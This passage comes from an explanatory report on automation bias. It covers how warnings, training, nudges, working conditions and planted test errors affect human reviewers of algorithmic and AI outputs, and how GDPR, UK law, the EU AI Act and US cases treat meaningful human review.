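| 175 students | 29% | 20% if told "80% correct", 13% if told "20% wrong" |
| 198 people online | 30% | 17% |
| 243 people online | 35% | 32% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy. Students who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than those who read "80% correct", but the difference was not statistically significant. When the third experiment repeated the general warning from the second, most of the warning's benefit disappeared. People in that experiment who worked without AI misclassified only 4% of these samples, so the AI caused far more errors than the warning prevented.

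The warning may have had a more lasting benefit. After the researchers switched off the AI, the unwarned group still made significantly more errors than people who had never used it (24% against 6%). The warned group, at 15%, did not differ significantly from either group.

In the third experiment, more than 80% of participants who used the AI said they had noticed errors, whether or not they had been warned, and on average they put the error rate at about 20%. They still followed many of the wrong recommendations. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* also describes clinicians who followed incorrect advice on chest X-rays after hearing that the system was unreliable. A warning is worth including because it takes almost no effort, but an organisation shouldn't count it as a safeguard.

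Training has a similar record. The doctors in Qazi's first trial, described earlier, were less accurate when shown planted errors, despite 20 hours of AI training. Research that predates these AI systems is also mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a trial in which mental health professionals made fewer diagnostic errors after learning about common mistakes in reasoning, but in another study, training in cognitive forcing did not reduce medical students' errors. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians practise on deliberately wrong AI outputs. That sounds more promising than a lecture, but it is an untested proposal.

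Qazi's team had more success with a *nudge*, which changes how the screen presents information but leaves people free to choose. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors did a task similar to the one in the first trial, but this time all of them saw planted errors in three of ChatGPT's six recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured signal for each recommendation. The researchers set the colour by averaging three AI models' stated confidence in the recommendation. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, and green meant all three models were completely confident.

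The nudge produced the 7.6-point gain mentioned earlier (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The signal shows doctors which recommendations to doubt, so it works more like a second opinion than a general warning. The trial can't separate the benefit of the signal from that of the accuracy figure.

The signal may also work less well outside the trial. The researchers planted the errors, and other models may be good at recognising deliberate flaws. A real mistake can come from a gap in knowledge that all three models share, and the signal could then be green. One of the three models was also rating its own recommendation. An agency that wants to copy the design should first check how often its own tool's real errors get a red signal.

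### Working conditions

A reviewer who spots an error must still be willing and able to act on it. Researchers seem not to have directly tested most of the following conditions on people who review risk scores, so the case for those conditions depends on evidence from other tasks.

Rosbach and colleagues note that studies of time pressure have had conflicting results and that its effect may depend on the task, so giving reviewers more time may not always help. An organisation could start by giving them more time for cases in which their first judgment differs from the algorithm's output.

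The evidence for giving reviewers authority is stronger, because decisions in immigration detention and child protection changed with the rules about approval and defaults, although other factors also varied in those comparisons. Supervisors who question only overrides can add to reviewers' fear of blame. They could instead examine a random sample of decisions without seeing the tool's recommendations, so that reviewers face the same questions whether they accept a bad recommendation or reject a good one.

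The same principle applies to written reasons. Asking staff for a reason only when they override a recommendation is likely to discourage overrides, as Beck's experiment suggested. Asking for a reason when they accept one too would remove the difference, but no direct test shows that this improves decisions. Staff who accept 90% of recommendations would mostly be explaining why they agreed, and would soon start pasting in a standard sentence. One short question for every case, such as which fact in the file mattered most, might hold their attention better.

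Rewards for accuracy are also untested in this setting. In Vasconcelos's maze study, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each maze they got right instead of 1 cent. Beck's bonus made no clear difference, perhaps because most people did not expect to win it. Courts and agencies would struggle to pay staff per correct decision because they often can't tell which decisions were correct.

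Feedback on outcomes has the same difficulty. It could even make decisions worse, as when a single serious case made the weaker judges in Angelova's study stricter. Feedback should therefore cover many cases at once. For example, a judge could learn that police later arrested 12 of the last 100 defendants the judge released with a score of 4, compared with 14 of every 100 released by colleagues.

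### Planting errors in everyday work

An organisation can plant errors, as described earlier, by copying closed cases, changing one input in some of the copies so that the output is wrong, and mixing all the copies into the normal queue. It has to make sure nobody acts on the results. Staff should know that the practice exists but not which cases are tests.

Five planted errors a month would be too few to make reviewers in a busy office unusually alert, but would add up to 60 in a year. If reviewers correct 36 of the 60, their long-run correction rate for errors of that kind is probably between 47% and 71%.

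It also helps to record whether the reviewer opened the document that exposes the error. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tracked similar lookups by an AI model that reviewed financial figures drafted by another AI. In one experiment, the model corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line exposing the error, so the misses came from not looking. This isn't direct evidence about people, who may look and still defer to the tool. But an office that keeps the same record can tell whether its reviewers are failing to look or looking and still deferring. Reviewers who never open the document may need more time or an easier link to it, while those who open it and still approve the output may need more authority or a more honest account of the tool's accuracy.

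### Setting up the review

An organisation could put these choices into practice in the following order.

1. Compare staff alone, the tool alone and staff with the tool on similar cases, and agree how much worse one kind of error is than the other.
2. Send people the cases they judge better than the tool and those where a mistake would be serious, plus a random sample of the rest.
3. In a random share of cases, record the reviewer's judgment before showing the output, and investigate if the rate of disagreement changes sharply.
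4. Link each input to its source, and give reviewers specific checks for the errors the tool is known to make.
5. Ask the same question about agreements and overrides, and have supervisors examine both.
6. Plant errors and correct outputs every month, and record which documents reviewers open.
7. Before the review starts, write down the results that would end reliance on it, and name someone with the power to act on them.

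For the last step, an agency might require reviewers to catch at least half of the planted errors. If they catch 15 out of 60, their true catch rate is plausibly between about 16% and 37%, so the review has clearly failed. The review also fails if overrides do more harm than good on cases with known answers, after the agency has weighted the two kinds of error. The right threshold depends on how much an uncaught error harms someone, so an agency that detains people should require a higher catch rate than one that sends reminder letters.

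After either result, the agency should stop presenting human review as a protection and stop using the tool wherever an uncaught error could seriously harm someone. If staff do better without the tool, the agency should switch it off. If the tool does better alone, the agency must reduce the tool's errors before using it for those decisions again, because reviewers have shown that they won't catch enough of them.

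## What the law requires of human review

An agency can comply with most laws on human review even if its reviewers miss most of the tool's errors. These laws usually require that a person take a real part in the decision, or be able to, without requiring that person to correct a minimum share of errors.

### When producing a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to give their side, contest the result and get a human to intervene. They can also ask for meaningful information about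 the logic behind the decision. A separate EU directive places similar limits on police and criminal justice authorities.

A bank that refuses loans by computer therefore needs one of the three exceptions, unless its staff really make the decisions. This gives a bank with automated refusals a reason to hire someone to approve whatever the computer recommends. Companies can also avoid the rule by having one company calculate the score and another act on it.

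The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, dealt with the second method in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA to explain, it told her the score and described in general terms how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

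The CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA, which calculated the score, would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the score had been calculated. The ruling left the German court to decide whether German law authorised the scores, and did not itself make them illegal.

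Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out that the same score can now be a decision at one bank and not at another. Suppose 100 applicants at each of two banks score below the cutoff. Bank A refuses all of them, while staff at Bank B read each applicant's accounts and lend to 30. SCHUFA produced the scores for both banks in the same way, but it probably made a decision only about Bank A's applicants. It has to inform people about automated decisions before it knows how a bank will use the score.

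The refusal rate, like a judge's rate of agreement with a tool, is an imperfect guide to what a bank's staff do. To tell whether the staff agreed with the score after careful thought or just copied it, a court would need to know what they read, or what they thought before they saw the score.

The Dutch data protection authority recently fined Uber about EUR 825 million for automated decisions made with a "complete absence of human intervention", as its French counterpart reports in CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). In cases dating from 2018 to 2022, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low, according to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed, and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch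 regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Even if the fine stands, it will not show how much a reviewer must do, because the authority found no human review at all.

### What makes human involvement "meaningful" in Britain

Britain kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with rules that are more permissive and rely more on safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Organisations can now automate more decisions, provided they tell people about them and let people respond, get human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

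Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the equivalent provision for law enforcement, uses the same test and also requires anyone applying it to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which includes risk scores.

Under the regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), reviewers should assess the case before the decision takes effect, consider the relevant data, understand the system's logic and limitations, and have the authority to change the outcome. They should do this for every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human review. The guidance was a draft when its consultation closed in May 2026, and ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November,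 still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

An agency can still have staff review only some cases, as the previous section recommended. But on the ICO's reading, the cases that nobody reviews are automated decisions, and the people affected must get the safeguards for such decisions.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers the regulator examined thought their recruitment software only supported human decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were making solely automated ones. In its case study, software rates job applicants red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every application, but reads the green ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. If the manager had weighed every applicant's answers and CV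 alongside the rating, all the decisions would have been human ones.

This test is better at detecting weak automation bias than strong. Suppose a council's software gives a housing applicant low priority because it has missed a doctor's letter. An officer who approves the result without opening the file has not meaningfully taken part. A second officer reads the letter, sees that it contradicts the software, and approves the result anyway because the software is usually right. This decision would probably pass the test, because the officer considered the evidence and had the power to act on it. But the applicant gets the same wrong result. An officer who overrides good recommendations for bad reasons could also pass. The European Data Protection Supervisor's definition, quoted earlier, is more demanding because it requires human involvement to improve the quality of decisions.

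### Automation bias in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The reviewer must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias by name, and requires providers to enable reviewers to remain aware of this tendency to rely too much on the output. Under Article 26, the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

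These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in law enforcement, employment and credit assessment. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the date for AI built into products as 2 August 2028.

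A provider could try to meet the awareness duty with an on-screen warning and a training module. The experiments on warnings and training described earlier suggest this would achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and working context as causes of the bias. For example, a software company that explains automation bias to a caseworker can't stop the caseworker's employer from allowing only two minutes per case.

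Laux and Ruschemeier also discuss how hard the duty would be to enforce, partly because automation bias is difficult to prove. Someone harmed by a decision would need to show that the output was wrong, that the reviewer had evidence against it, and that the reviewer would have decided differently without seeing the output. The last is the hardest to show. Suppose reviewers approve 100 wrong recommendations, and a trial shows that similar staff would have made 70 of the same mistakes without the tool. Deference to the tool then caused about 30 of the mistakes, but nobody can tell which 30. Each person can show only a 30% chance that the tool changed the decision.

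A record of the reviewer's first judgment would help by showing whose reviewer had the right answer and abandoned it. A regulator could also rely on the requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively", without addressing bias. If reviewers miss most planted errors, the agency will struggle to argue that they can oversee the system effectively.

### Judges' discretion in the United States

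US courts have allowed risk scores at sentencing partly because the judge remains free to disagree with them. The best-known case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges after a drive-by shooting, and the sentencing judge referred to his high COMPAS scores when sending him to prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because the company that sold COMPAS kept its formula secret, so he could not check the scores.

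The court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may use COMPAS to inform certain parts of a sentence but not to determine it, and that the report containing the scores must list the concerns raised about the tool. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence, so citing only a high score would break this rule. A judge can comply by citing the seriousness of the crime and a long record, and could give those reasons whether or not the score had changed the decision.

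Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, calls the court's reasoning contradictory. The court praised risk tools for improving sentencing but defended the use of one in Loomis's case on the ground that he would have received the same sentence without it. A tool can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. On a more charitable reading, a score may tip a close case as one factor among several, and the remark about Loomis's sentence shows only that his case was not close. But this reading makes it even harder to verify that a judge has followed the rule, because nobody can observe how much weight the judge gave the score.

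Other US rules cover only certain organisations or technologies. A 2020 Washington State law lets government agencies use facial recognition in some circumstances, but requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions. California's privacy regulations, adopted in 2025, are more specific. For a decision to count as human, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These regulations cover businesses, so they don't apply to bail hearings or child protection.

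An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office (M-25-21) requires federal agencies to have human oversight of "high-impact" AI, test it before use, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. The testing requirement goes further than the laws above, but the memorandum does not specify how many errors reviewers must catch.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Fourteen emphasised human discretion, as in *Loomis*, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Green objects to all three approaches in a five-step argument.

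1. Policymakers know that algorithms can be inaccurate, biased or inflexible, and allow governments to use them on the condition that a person oversees each decision.
2. People can't reliably provide that oversight. They defer to wrong outputs and override right ones, and neither training nor explanations have solved this.
3. The condition therefore leaves the original problems in place.
4. It still makes the algorithm look safe, so agencies adopt tools that they should have improved or rejected.
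5. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who made the final decision, although that person did not choose or design the tool.

Green illustrates the last step with a case from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of an obviously wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work and said that facial recognition had not failed. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

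The evidence in earlier sections tests the second step most directly. It is supported by Angelova's study, where most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm, but Allegheny's call workers are evidence against it because they partly made up for missing data. Green mentions the call workers but gives more weight to studies in which people did badly. The Colorado trial, in which children seem to have done better when staff could see the scores, came later. Green's claim holds if "reliably" means that an agency can't assume its reviewers will catch errors, but it would be wrong if it meant that reviewers never do.

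There is less evidence for the fourth step. Green shows that courts and agencies use human oversight to defend their algorithms. The Austrian employment service, for example, praised its tool as objective, then called it a mere "second opinion" when people criticised it. But this doesn't show how many agencies would have rejected a tool if they couldn't promise human review. Some might have bought it anyway and let it decide alone.

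Part of the argument applies however well reviewers perform. If a tool violates people's rights even when it is accurate, as critics say police facial recognition does, a reviewer who corrects every error still won't make it acceptable. Green adds that good oversight could make such a tool harder to oppose.

### Making the agency prove its case first

Green would require an agency to write a report, before it adopts a tool, explaining why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. The proposal would ban some uses outright. For the rest, whether an algorithm is appropriate would depend on how much the decision requires individual judgment and how far tests show that the algorithm can be trusted.

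| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is trustworthy | Mostly or entirely the algorithm | People by default, with the algorithm only if tests show that it helps |
| Algorithm is not trustworthy | People by default, with the algorithm only if tests show that it helps | People alone |

If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency would also need evidence that the reviewers can oversee it and that decisions improve. Green suggests testing the arrangement with members of the public, then with the professionals who would use it, and monitoring it after adoption. The agency would submit its report to the public or an elected body for approval. Green's model for a city is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's permission to use surveillance technology.

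Amsterdam did much of this voluntarily with Smart Check, but it ran the pilot on real applications despite the Participation Council's objections. Green's proposal would have required an elected body to approve the model before the pilot.

Passing the proposal's first test would not be enough, because laboratory tests can't fully predict how reviewers will behave at work, and that behaviour can change after adoption, as it did in Kentucky. An agency that can't meet the burden of proof may also continue with human decisions that nobody has tested, like those of Amsterdam's caseworkers. Green rightly replies that governments can reform their decisions without adopting the algorithm, but a fair process would still examine the existing decisions as closely as the proposed tool.

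### What review is for besides accuracy

Defenders of human review can reply that catching errors is only one of its purposes. Another is *contestability*, a person's ability to challenge a decision and have someone consider the challenge. For example, the defendant whose time in another county's jail was wrongly counted as a missed hearing could point out the mistake to a judge.

Green objects that a right to human intervention after the decision leaves the people already harmed to seek a correction themselves, and many of them don't know about the right or can't afford to use it. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses benefits to 1,000 people. If one in ten appeals and 60% of those win, appeals correct 60 errors. Routine review with Reviewer B's correction rate of 17.5% would correct 175. On those numbers, appeals can't replace routine review, but they can correct errors it misses, because the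 person affected often knows something not in the file.

Dignity is another reason for human review. Many people feel that a decision to jail them or take away their child should come from someone who has listened to them, even if a computer would be right slightly more often. This is a better argument for a proper hearing than for most of the review that agencies provide. A defendant who gets a few minutes by video, as in Angelova's study, has little chance to be heard.

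Human review also gives the public someone to hold responsible. Green worries that this will be a junior employee. The law can prevent that by placing the duty on the organisation, as the GDPR does. The Dutch authority fined Uber rather than its support staff. The risk of blaming an employee is greater when an organisation does have a reviewer, because it can then say its procedure was sound and the reviewer failed to follow it. A reviewer can fairly be held responsible for ignoring a document in the file, but not for a caseload that left no time to open it or for a model trained on the wrong label.

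Some reviewers do correct errors, and a law that gave up on review would lose those corrections. This is a good argument against abolishing human review, but it doesn't defeat Green's proposal, which would keep review wherever an agency can show that it works. Dignity and contestability do require one change to the proposal. Someone facing jail or the removal of a child should get a hearing before a person with the power to change the decision, even if tests show that the algorithm is more accurate alone.
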